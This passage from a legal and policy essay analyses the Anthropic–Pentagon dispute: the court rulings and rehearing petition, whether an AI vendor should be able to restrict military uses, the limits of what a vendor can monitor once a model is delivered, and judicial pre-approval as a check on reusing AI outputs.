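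The two courts also gave different weight to Anthropic's technical control. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could use backdoors to disable Claude during a military operation. By August the government had largely abandoned that claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The D.C. Circuit majority read the law as turning "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It considered the lack of backdoor access irrelevant because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever.

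That reasoning could discourage other companies from asking for limits on use. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of a restriction the government dislikes. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

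On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials support the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because that court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

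OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon just as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. In a leaked memo to his staff, which Lin's order quotes, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". As a competitor's opinion, this is poor evidence of what the contract achieves.

### Whether a vendor should hold this power

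The government's main argument is the democratic one that control of the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and "not a tech company", as MeriTalk quotes its position. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the government, added a practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Lawfare thought the designation had serious legal problems but accepted that Claude gave some real cause for concern about a vendor's reliability.

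Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. Anthropic based its two limits on knowledge of how its models fail. Amodei also argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law doesn't address. The donor list in request (c) is a small example. The word "veto" is an exaggeration, because when a company declines to sell for one purpose, the government can still pursue that purpose with another company's product. Anthropic also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

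Pentagon officials also say the disputed uses are already not permitted, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*. If so, writing the ban into the contract would change little about what soldiers and analysts may do, but it would give Anthropic a say in what "mass surveillance" means. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* similarly describes the disagreement as one over who decides which functions are safe for an AI tool.

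In principle, the government has the better argument about who should decide how it uses AI. Anthropic is unelected, and a company can loosen its terms under pressure from a large customer, as Anthropic mostly did. But a contract that permits "all lawful uses" lets the Pentagon judge its own conduct in secret, and the FBI's record suggests that an agency may read its own rules generously. The case for vendor limits is strongest where no independent body reviews the use.

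### What a vendor can see

A vendor can hardly tell whether its customer keeps to contractual limits on use, so the argument over principle may matter less. Lin's order describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access the model, change it, shut it down or read the prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software that produces them can't block anything.

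Before it delivers a model, Anthropic can influence how the model behaves. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and the company worked with the agency to fix this. A refusal takes effect at the moment of use, which a contract can't do, but it depends on what the prompt reveals. A request to match 300 account names with a table of donations could look like routine office work.

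Once the ransomware map exists, a clerk can copy it into a spreadsheet and work from it without using AI. The vendor's terms might still formally apply to the output, but the company would learn of a violation only from a leak, a lawsuit or an official who chose to report it. A ban on "mass surveillance" probably would not cover a list of 300 people.

### Getting a judge's approval first

The Privacy Act, M-25-21 and the Pentagon's contracts all let the agency decide whether to reuse an output. Congress can require more, as it does in the tax code. The exception ICE used covers taxpayers' addresses, as well as information that the IRS gets from sources other than the taxpayer. To get the tax return itself, investigators of nontax crimes normally need an order from a federal judge. They must show reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that the return may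 be relevant. They must also show that they can't reasonably get the information elsewhere.

By analogy, the police in request (b) might get such an order for the one profile that mentions false invoices, though a judge could ask why they don't start with the invoices. They couldn't get one for the other 299 because they can't name a specific crime, and the official in request (c) couldn't get one because he or she isn't alleging any crime.

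Kollar-Kotelly's order adds a lighter form of supervision by requiring the IRS to notify the court before it makes further disclosures to ICE under the exception. The IRS can give notice under seal to protect an investigation. The D.C. Circuit approved of the notice requirement because an unlawful disclosure "would likely be difficult or impossible to remedy". A rule for AI outputs could work the same way, with the agency telling a judge about each new purpose and the judge stepping in only when something looks wrong. For now the IRS has to give notice only because several organizations sued it, and the duty could end with their case.
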